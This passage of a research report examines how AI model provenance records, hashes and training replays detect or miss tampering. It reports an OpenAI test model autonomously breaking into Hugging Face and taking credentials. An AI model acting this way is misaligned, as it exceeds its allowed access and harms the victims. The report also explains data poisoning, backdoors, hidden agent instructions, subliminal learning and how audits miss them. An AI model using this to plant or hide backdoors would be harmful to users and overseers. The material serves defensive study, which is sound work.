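where T is the compression, W is the original weights and θ is the recipe, which sets how precisely to store each part of the model. C is calibration data, statistics on which weights matter most, and M covers other contents such as the tokenizer. E is the computing environment, including the version of the compression program and how somebody compiled it. E matters because different computers can round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference in rounding can change the stored result. Two honest people who start from the same F may therefore get files with different hashes.

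Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories of compressed models in the GGUF format. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly. By comparison, volunteers can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and get identical files.

All 198 repositories failed, but this was almost inevitable because GGUF has no field for the computing environment. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using the documentation alone, they matched none of the files in the most common compressed type. After they worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and in some cases the exact recipe, they matched seven of the eight files on one common type of processor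 and five on another.

A fix looks achievable. In Liu and Tsai's tests, one compiler setting made all the computers produce identical files and worsened the model's predictions by a negligible 0.06%, but it is not yet the default. People who compress models would also have to publish a signed list of everything they used, including the calibration data, which Liu and Tsai could not recreate exactly.

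A check that accepts small differences in the weights and rejects only large ones can miss tampering. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker who made small changes at random could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million in a model of F's size, without standing out from honest variation. Their test also missed a more targeted edit to the part of the model that turns words into numbers.

Spot checks are similarly weak against small alterations. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks, a single random check finds one with probability m/N, and k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − m/N)^k. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3N/m checks. F has roughly 31 million blocks of 256 weights, so if the attacker altered 1,000 of them, a checker would need to recompute about 94,000. If the attacker altered only one, it would be simpler to recompute the whole file.

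Even an exact match shows only that compressing F produces Q. If F has a backdoor, repeating the compression will still reproduce Q, including any trace of the backdoor that survived.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the models that these checks are meant to protect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the break-in, which reached part of the company's production systems, to "an autonomous AI agent system". CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) later identified the intruder as a model that OpenAI was testing, which had carried out the attack on its own.

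The attack on Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset in the company's data-processing system, according to *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026). The dataset was a way into the company's computers, not training material for a model, so this was not data poisoning in the usual sense. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use.

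Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site. It made a stronger claim about its own software, which it said it had verified as clean. Verification suggests that investigators compared the files with known good copies, while finding no evidence of tampering could mean that they searched the access logs and saw nothing suspicious. Grafana Labs, a victim of the TanStack attack, similarly reported that outside investigators had found "no evidence of code tampering" in the software it delivers to users.

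There is no reason to think that anyone altered a public model in the Hugging Face incident. But proving that every file is unchanged would require hashes made before the break-in and stored where the intruder could not reach them. A hash on the same site as the model is weaker evidence, because someone who can replace the weights may be able to replace the hash too.

Users can check a signed model against the developer's signature themselves, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation, and the entry in Sigstore's public log shows whether the signature is older than the intrusion. For an unsigned model, the uploader can compare the hosted file with the original, if they kept it. Other users could compare it with a copy they downloaded before July.

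## Poisoned training data: what dataset records catch

Developers can hash and sign a dataset just as they can a model. But a hash can reveal poisoning only if someone computed it before the attacker altered the data, and attackers often alter web data before anyone hashes it.

### Pictures that change after the dataset comes out

The makers of many large image datasets in the early 2020s published only a list of web addresses with captions, and users downloaded the pictures themselves. This saved storage and was meant to avoid copyright and privacy problems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described a cheap way to attack such a list.

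When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and decide what later users of the dataset download from its addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and its later users see different images at the same address. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, for less than $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

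An attacker may need much less than 0.01%. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model misidentified a picture they had chosen. They also bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests, without serving any harmful images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had done this in practice and found none.

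Publishing a hash of every image stops this attack, because the download program can then discard any image that doesn't match. The researchers warned the makers, who then added hashes to six datasets. The researchers also added an optional check to the most popular download program.

Hashes reveal a replaced picture only if they are computed from the picture itself and someone checks them. Two older collections of face photographs came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each collection used them. LAION-5B's hashes covered only the web address and the caption, so an attacker could have replaced a picture without changing its hash.

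### Pages that change innocently

Websites also resize, crop and re-encode their pictures for ordinary reasons, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, an image dataset from 2018, and compared it with what the same addresses returned in 2023:

| | Images |
|---|---|
| In the 2018 copy | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
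| Still matching the original hash | 1.1 million |

A strict hash check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, probably almost all of them needlessly. When the researchers searched the dataset for domains that had new owners and now returned different images, they found only one, owned by a speculator who was showing an advertisement. Mismatched hashes are therefore about as weak a warning sign as the mismatched dates in the drug pedigrees.

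A perceptual hash stays the same when an image changes only slightly. Filtering with it would keep most of the harmless images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

A developer can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of the data, since a stored file doesn't change by itself. The developer of B could hash D1 on the day it finished collecting the pages and later prove that nobody had changed them since. This is worth doing because it rules out tampering inside the company, but it can't show whether the pages were already poisoned when they were collected.

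### Poison that arrives just before the snapshot

The second attack in the 2023 paper exploits this gap. Wikipedia does not let developers crawl its live pages, so they download a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia. If an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even though volunteers usually remove vandalism from the live page within minutes.

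The attacker has to know when the program will reach the article. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through its articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An article that the program reached five hours into the last snapshot would therefore come up about five hours into the next one:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the time the new snapshot starts, tᵢ is the time it reaches article i, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous snapshot. Wikipedia doesn't publish the exact time it copied each article, but Carlini and colleagues estimated it from which edits appeared in earlier snapshots. Most of their predictions were right to within about half an hour. About a third of the malicious edits that volunteers reverted had stayed up for more than an hour, so an attacker would have had a reasonable chance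 of getting an edit into the snapshot.

From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a single snapshot. For other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves and based the estimates on records of past ones. Nobody could have reached these numbers in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals, but an attacker would need only a tiny fraction of 6.5%.

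A hash is useless here, because Wikipedia can compute it only once the snapshot exists, with the poison already inside.

A better approach would be for Wikipedia to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Based on past edits, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch in time from 50% to 90%. This approach depends on another kind of provenance record, Wikipedia's dated history of every edit.

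Most of the web has no such history. Common Crawl, for example, has no trusted earlier version to compare with and no editors to catch malicious changes. Legitimate web pages can also change completely overnight. The researchers suggested trusting only material that appears on many separate sites, but left the details to others.

### How few documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. A dataset's size therefore offers less protection than earlier researchers assumed. They thought an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

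The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text, normally about 20 tokens per weight, but mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents regardless of model size.

Each poisoned document started with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a simple backdoor, making the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a score that is higher for less predictable text, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than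 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As the models grew, this became a smaller and smaller share of the total:

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
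| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Whether the attack worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results don't show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and more complicated behaviour may take more documents. The researchers put the poison directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters, which might well remove pages of random tokens. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training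 on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Many models in use today are far larger than 13 billion weights, and the number of poisoned documents needed might not stay constant at that size. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that a bigger dataset dilutes the poison.

### What a list of main sources would show

Suppose B is as large as the biggest model in the study, and its 260 billion training tokens all come from the two million web domains in D1. The average domain then supplies 130,000 tokens.

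An attacker who put all 250 documents on one new website would supply 420,000 tokens, about three times the average. That might be enough to get the site onto the EU's list of the top 10% of domains, where it would be one unfamiliar name among 200,000. If the attacker spread the documents over 250 sites, each would supply 1,680 tokens, or 1.3% of the average, and probably none would make the list. The attacker could also post the documents on a big site that accepts public contributions, and the record would then list a source that everyone expects to see.

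Poisoned data is easier to hide in larger datasets. If 11 trillion tokens came from the same number of domains, the average domain would supply 5.5 million tokens, and even the attacker who used a single website would supply far fewer.

If a developer published the address of every page instead of just the main sources, the list would include the planted pages, but a reader would still have to recognise them. D1 contains about 155 million documents if the clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones. By the formula used for spot checks of compressed weights, someone would have to read about 1.9 million of them, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets fully, and TrojAI did not attempt to find poisoned examples within a dataset.

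### Testing the data source by source

Records of where data came from become more useful if a developer uses them to run experiments. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed what they believed was the first method to filter out poison this way. The team, at IBM Research, reasoned that an attacker can usually take over only some of the sources, such as a few sensors or user accounts. The poison should therefore be concentrated in a few groups:

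1. Sort the untrusted training data into groups by source.
2. Train one model on all of the data and another on everything except one group.
3. Test both models on a small set of examples that someone has verified.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, discard the group. Then repeat the process with the next one.

If A(D) is the accuracy on the verified examples of a model trained on data D, the rule is to discard group Dᵢ when

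A(D without Dᵢ) > A(D)

Grouping examples helps because a single bad example rarely affects a model enough to measure, while a hundred from the same sensor might. It also saves time, since an older method had to retrain the model at least once for every example.

In one simulation, two of 12 devices were malicious and supplied 200 of the 1,000 training examples. The poison reduced the model's accuracy by about 20%. With 280 verified examples, the method restored accuracy to nearly that of a model trained only on clean data, but with fewer than 120 it didn't help. In a second simulation, the method stopped working once half of the devices were malicious.

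Baracaldo and colleagues also described a version for developers who have no verified examples. It splits all the data into a training half and a test half and removes the suspected source's data from both, which requires a record of which source supplied each point. In a small demonstration with 200 honest data points and 30 poisoned ones, removing the poison from the training half alone lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the improved model's predictions conflicted with the poisoned points still in the test half. Removing the poison from both halves raised accuracy to 93%.

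These experiments used small, simple models and simulated devices, and each device sent either only honest data or only poisoned data. A real attacker would probably mix the two. The method can also lower accuracy by discarding good data. When each device supplied 50 examples and 10% of the devices were malicious, accuracy was 83.4% with the defence and 85.8% without it.

The other obstacle is that the method needs an extra training run for every source. Testing the two million domains in D1 one at a time would mean pretraining B two million times. The method is much more realistic for a fine-tuning dataset like D3, if a few contractors wrote it.

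### Why a backdoor passes the test

Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that the attacker wanted to make the model useless, so they looked for a loss of accuracy. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to perform well so that people will deploy it.

Suppose 20 contractors each wrote 2,000 of the 40,000 examples in D3. If one of them supplied 2,000 wrong answers, F might score 87% on the verified examples with that contractor's work and 90% without it, and the company would discard all 2,000. Suppose instead that the contractor supplied 1,750 good answers and 250 that train F to leak customers' details when its input contains a certain phrase. None of the verified examples contains the phrase, so F scores 90% either way. F might even score slightly worse without the contractor's examples, because the 1,750 good answers were useful, and the test result would then be a reason to keep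 all 2,000.

Experiments on real models support this. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on poisoned data, the model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as a model trained without the poisoned data.

IBM's description of the project, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, recommends the source-by-source method for poison that reduces performance. For backdoors, it recommends examining the computations inside the model. For example, an attacker might label pictures of stop signs bearing a sticky note as speed-limit signs. The model gives these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs, but its internal computations differ, so the poisoned pictures form a separate cluster. IBM reports that this method is more than 99% accurate on two sets of images. It requires the training data but no record of where the data came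 from.

### Agents that collect their own training data

Some training data comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks by browsing websites or using software tools. Developers often have a powerful "teacher" agent attempt thousands of tasks, then fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on recordings of what the teacher did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to plant a backdoor in the student. In most of the experiments, they tried to make the student send the user's private information to an attacker's server.

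The researchers first added poisoned recordings directly to the data. For an agent that handled retail customers' requests, 100 poisoned recordings among about 4,000 clean ones made the attack succeed 97% of the time. With 80 poisoned recordings, the success rate dropped to 1%, and 40 had no effect. For an agent that browsed the web, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with 454 poisoned examples among 45,000. The poisoned agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

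The second route, called environment poisoning, doesn't require access to the dataset. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or in the output of a tool, where a person wouldn't notice them but an agent will read them. The teacher obeys the instructions while collecting data and leaks the information. The recording then goes into the training data, and the student learns to do the same.

| | Retail agent | Web agent |
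|---|---|---|
| Poisoned recordings | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 92% |
| Ordinary tasks completed before | 23% | 1% |
| Ordinary tasks completed after | 44% | 16% |

The first row of success rates matters because hidden instructions can fool many agents without any poisoning. Fine-tuning on the recordings made the students much more vulnerable than they already were. The researchers used the same hidden instructions as the trigger in testing, so an attacker would also need to show those instructions to the finished agent.

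In this case, every entry in an excellent provenance record would be true. The record could list the teacher model, the websites it visited, the date of each visit and a hash of every recording. The recordings are also genuine, because the teacher did visit the page and send the data. As with the contaminated heparin, the record identifies the right source without showing that anything was wrong with it.

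Testing each data source separately probably wouldn't help either, because the student models became much better at their ordinary tasks. A developer who looked only at the scores would be pleased with the data.

The hidden instructions are visible in the text of the recordings, but automated screening caught only some of the poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues ran four "guardrail" models, which are trained to flag harmful content, over the poisoned data. The best result was on the web recordings, where one model flagged 69% of the poisoned examples and none of the clean ones. On the retail recordings, the best model caught 21% of the poisoned examples but also flagged half of the clean ones, apparently because customers' addresses and card numbers set it off. Two of the four models caught nothing. The researchers think the hidden instructions may have manipulated the guardrails as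 well.

They argue that even the best filter would leave enough poison for the attack to work. For the retail agent this is convincing, because about 158 poisoned recordings would remain and 100 were enough in the earlier test. It is less certain for the web agent, because more than 370 examples would remain, which is between the 225 that first had any effect and the 454 that worked almost every time.

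Three more rounds of training on clean tasks didn't remove the backdoor from a poisoned retail agent. Its task completion rate rose by about ten percentage points, and the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. Training rewarded the agent only for completing tasks, so nothing discouraged it from leaking data.

A record could still help a developer prevent this attack if it lists every page and tool that the teacher used in each recording. The developer can then keep only the recordings from sites it controls or has reason to trust, but that would exclude most of the web, where agents most need practice.

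### Data written by another model

Anyone who looked at the code of those web pages could see the hidden instructions. But in some experiments, the training data contains nothing suspicious, and the only warning is the name of the model that wrote it.

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

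1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" much more often than before.

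A person could read every line of this dataset and find only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) concludes that standard audits of training data would not catch the signal.

A fondness for cats is harmless, but other traits can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count the letters in words, then had it answer unrelated everyday questions. A student trained on those answers also got better at counting letters, but a student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers did not. The paper also reports that backdoors can pass from teacher to student.

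Researchers disagree about how reliable the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they fine-tuned the student with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In one test, a student named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so up to 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only about 13% of the time with no system prompt. These limits would make the effect awkward for an attacker to use.

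The effect is also strongest when the teacher and the student are versions of the same base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two students on the same million lists of numbers, generated by a version of the model Qwen with a preference for cats. The student based on Qwen named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The student based on Llama, an unrelated model, did so in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports small but statistically significant transfer between different models. Ordinary prose may carry traits between unrelated models more easily than numbers do, according to earlier work summarised in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

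One explanation for this pattern is that the teacher's preference slightly shifts its choice of numbers in a way that depends on its exact weights. A student with nearly the same weights can best imitate those choices by shifting in the same direction, and so it picks up the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account. It isolates the direction inside a model that corresponds to a trait, and shows that pushing the model in that direction helped it predict its own trait-influenced text more reliably than such text from another model.

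Here a provenance record can reveal a risk that the data cannot. Suppose a teacher model wrote all of D3. If the record lists the teacher as a version of B, then the teacher and F share a base model, and Company Two has a good reason to test the teacher before using its output. If a person or an unrelated model wrote D3, this risk is much smaller. The hash, size and subject matter of D3 would not distinguish these cases.

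A record should include the teacher's exact version and system prompt as well as its name. In the cat experiment, the teacher was an ordinary public model with one extra instruction, so a record that listed only the model's name would be accurate but would look harmless. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of how harmful behaviour spreads in this way, found that the teacher determines the direction in which the student's behaviour changes, while the data affects only the size of the change.

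Even a complete record could not show that anything had gone wrong, because a teacher with a hidden backdoor would have the same name and innocent prompt as a clean one. Hadley and Gultepe are working on a more direct check, and found that the weight changes the data would cause in a model line up with the trait they had given the teacher. This might eventually let auditors detect the signal itself, but so far the researchers have shown this alignment only for traits they planted and knew how to look for.

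## Backdoors added by a trainer or inherited from another model

In the attacks on training data so far, the developer who wrote the provenance record was usually a victim, but the developer can also be the attacker. Company Two might backdoor F and then write F's record itself, or one of its engineers might secretly backdoor F. Company Two might also be honest but fine-tune a copy of B that already had a backdoor.

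A dishonest company can lie in the record, for example by leaving out a dataset, but an attacker often doesn't need to lie. If the backdoor came with B, everything Company Two writes about its own work is true. The backdoor may well survive fine-tuning. The one in Boisvert and colleagues' retail agent survived three more rounds of clean training.

### What a list of datasets leaves out

A model's weights depend on more than its data. Roughly,

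F = Train(B, D3, code, architecture, seed)

The seed is the number a computer uses to generate the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. A truthful list of datasets covers D3 and, at best, the data behind B. An attacker can change something else without altering any of that data.

The training code often modifies the examples in D3 after loading them, for instance by shortening long texts. If an insider changed the code to also alter the content of a few examples, the stored copy of D3 would still have the correct hash. To catch this, an auditor would have to read the code and confirm that it was the code the company ran.

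The dataset list would also be the same if somebody had hidden the backdoor in the model's architecture or added it while compressing F into Q. In principle, an attacker could prepare F so that it misbehaves only after compression, so even thorough tests of F would find nothing.

The seed is the item on the list that matters in the best-known theoretical result about backdoors, though it looks the least dangerous.

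### The undetectability theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor and keeps a secret key. It then sells applicants a service that tells them which few digits of their application to change to get approved. The paper examines whether the bank could ever detect the backdoor.

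They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Let h be the honest model, h′ the backdoored one, and A any program that runs in a feasible amount of time and answers "backdoored" or "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

|Pr[A(h′) = backdoored] − Pr[A(h) = backdoored]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the size of the problem, n, grows. In practice, A can do no better than guess.

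"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models", by Goldwasser and colleagues, has two main results, which differ in how much of the model a tester can see. In the first, the tester can only send inputs to the model and look at the answers. The paper proves that a trainer can then add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, nobody can produce such a signature or find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who could read the model file might still notice the part that checks signatures, which the method doesn't hide.

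In the second result, A can see the architecture, the training data, every weight and even the random numbers that the trainer used. The proof covers a simple kind of model with one hidden layer, whose answer for an input x is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer uses exactly the data and algorithm that the bank specified, but draws the "random" numbers from a source with a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the model's answer to any input by changing the input slightly. To detect the backdoor, anyone else would have to distinguish the numbers from truly random ones, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers think these problems are hard enough to base new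 encryption on them. The paper also includes a similar result for another type of one-layer network, based on a different assumption.

This is close to the worst case for a provenance record. The record could accurately list the data, the algorithm, the architecture and every weight without revealing the backdoor. Even a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not help unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

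### What the theorem leaves open

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad if it is taken to mean every backdoor in every classifier, since a careless attacker may still leave plenty of evidence.

The second result also doesn't cover models trained in the ordinary way. Language models have many layers, and training normally starts from random weights and adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept, and leave open whether someone could plant a similar backdoor in the starting weights and have it survive training. Using the backdoor is also risky for the attacker, because the same small change works on every input, and anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can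 copy the change.

Some triggers are rules that many different inputs satisfy, such as a style of writing, so blocking one phrase achieves little and a defender has to work out the rule. A more recent theorem, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), shows that if the rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, an attacker cannot choose one that, as with a digital signature, only the attacker can ever work out.

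The argument is short. Suppose the attacker trains a model on a set S of examples, each labelled by whether it satisfies the secret rule V. If the backdoor works, the trained model has learned to recognise V. A defender with a similar set of labelled examples can therefore run the same training and use the result:

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Here B checks whether the backdoor fires on x, so h_S predicts which inputs satisfy V about as accurately as the attacker's own model does. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, but when it was cryptographically hard, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

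This doesn't give Company Two a way to find a backdoor in F, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a company that suspects nothing won't have any. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers. Still, it suggests that if better records could prove that nobody had interfered with the weights, the code or the random numbers, an attacker would mostly be left with poisoned data, where this kind of perfect secrecy is much harder to achieve.

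### Replaying parts of a training run

A training log that nobody can edit afterwards can still be wrong, because a dishonest trainer can enter false values from the start. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that connects a dataset to the finished model through a chain of hashes. An auditor can confirm that the ledger's entries are intact, but has to repeat some of the training to check that it happened as recorded.

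Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed an early method for doing this without repeating all of it. If the developer of B used it, the process would go like this:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every example and combines these hashes with a number r of its choice to get the seed: s = H(H(d₁), …, H(dₐ), r). The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples.
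2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The auditor recomputes the seed and checks that the starting weights and the order follow from it.
5. The auditor checks whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data that supposedly produced it.
6. The auditor picks some stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training there and compares the results.

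The first step prevents the developer from training B on secret data and then inventing an innocent dataset to match, because changing a single character of one example would change the whole order. It should also make the tampered random numbers in Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction much harder to use, because the developer could try different values of r but could not choose the random numbers directly.

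Step 5 works because models briefly remember text they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss is a score for how badly the model with weights W predicts a text. M should jump just after the model trains on d. If it doesn't, the developer probably skipped d or made up the checkpoint.

Checking 1% of the data in this way would add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting the replays in step 6. In experiments on a language model with 124 million weights, the method exposed several kinds of false record, including one that joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another. It was weaker at detecting secret additions, because an auditor can't test for data that nobody has mentioned. When the researchers added undeclared computer code amounting to 5% of one stretch of training, the memory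 test found nothing, but replaying that stretch revealed the difference.

A backdoor may need far less than 5%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors or small direct edits to the weights.

### Making the reruns match

Small changes can escape detection because rerunning training gives slightly different results even when nobody has tampered with it, so the auditor has to accept results that are close but not identical. The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but different processor models add long lists of numbers in different orders, and training involves an enormous number of additions.

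*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that handles differences between graphics processors. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the intermediate results, and logs which way the close cases were rounded. An auditor who follows the log gets exactly the same weights on a different type of processor. The paper demonstrates this on three types, with models of up to 117 million weights.

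If the auditor's weights don't match the trainer's, the two can quickly find where the difference began. They compare hashes of the checkpoint halfway through to learn which half contains the first difference, then repeat the comparison within that half. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge then has to rerun only one short stretch of training. But the auditor must first repeat the entire training run. Cryptographic proofs could avoid that, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to process a single batch of 16 inputs.

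Two projects from 2026 apply exact replay to larger models:

| | ReplayAudit | Open-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Checking an outside company's fine-tuning | Letting the public check pretraining |
| Size of model | Up to 14 billion weights in replay tests | 1.6 billion weights |
| Where the replay works | Same type of processor and same software | NVIDIA and Apple graphics processors, ordinary processors |
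| Effect on training | 13% to 50% slower for a 7-billion-weight model | About five to seven times slower |

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) require the trainer to seal its records before learning which steps the auditor will check. In one test they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps, planting two false reports and one skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random and rejected the run at step 35, where the replay changed the weights but the record showed no change. The check took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363.

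The auditor can also concentrate on steps where the reported figures look unusual. When the trainer had used the wrong learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, this approach cut audit time by 49% to 67%. When the trainer had skipped updates, the steps didn't stand out, and the audit took 38% longer than one that chose steps purely at random. A trainer who knows the auditor's method would presumably try to make a bad step look ordinary.

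*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn rewrote the arithmetic used to train its language model Open-1B so that different hardware would give identical results. Gensyn published the training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program that lets anyone replay a step at home. Nobody could replay the whole run on a home computer, so the idea is for many volunteers to check different steps.

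Gensyn estimates that training this way takes about five times as long as standard training, but that estimate leaves out the time spent computing a hash at every step. With hashing, Open-1B trained at about 169,000 tokens per second, while the standard software reached 1.1 million on the same machines, nearly seven times as many. Partly because training was so slow, Gensyn trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B does worse on standard tests.

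A developer can therefore make training repeatable, though it usually isn't, by planning for it from the start and accepting that it will run more slowly. It is too late for a buyer to request this once F is finished.

### What a replay can miss

Like spot checks of compressed weights, replaying a few steps at random is weak against small changes. For ten checks in a run of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculate a 5% chance of detection if one step is bad and 41% if ten are. (The real odds can be somewhat better, because replaying one step often means replaying a few before it.)

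Auditors' odds are worse in pretraining. Each step of Open-1B's main training phase processed 4.7 million tokens, so the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fill less than a tenth of one step. The whole run had roughly 85,000 steps. If 100 of them contained undeclared documents, auditors would need to check about 2,500 steps at random for a 95% chance of finding one. If all the documents were in one step, they would need to check 95% of the run. Poison confined to one step might not have a lasting effect, but auditors can't assume so.

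Even a complete replay shows only whether the developer followed the declared procedure. The planted pages in D1 would pass, because the auditor would train on the same pages and get the same backdoored weights. Xia and colleagues explicitly leave this case out of scope. Donaghy and colleagues write that their system can reveal backdoors that depend on undisclosed data. This is right as long as someone replays the relevant steps, but the replay would reproduce a backdoor in the published data or code. Auditors also have to trust Gensyn's arithmetic library, which the paper describes as proprietary.

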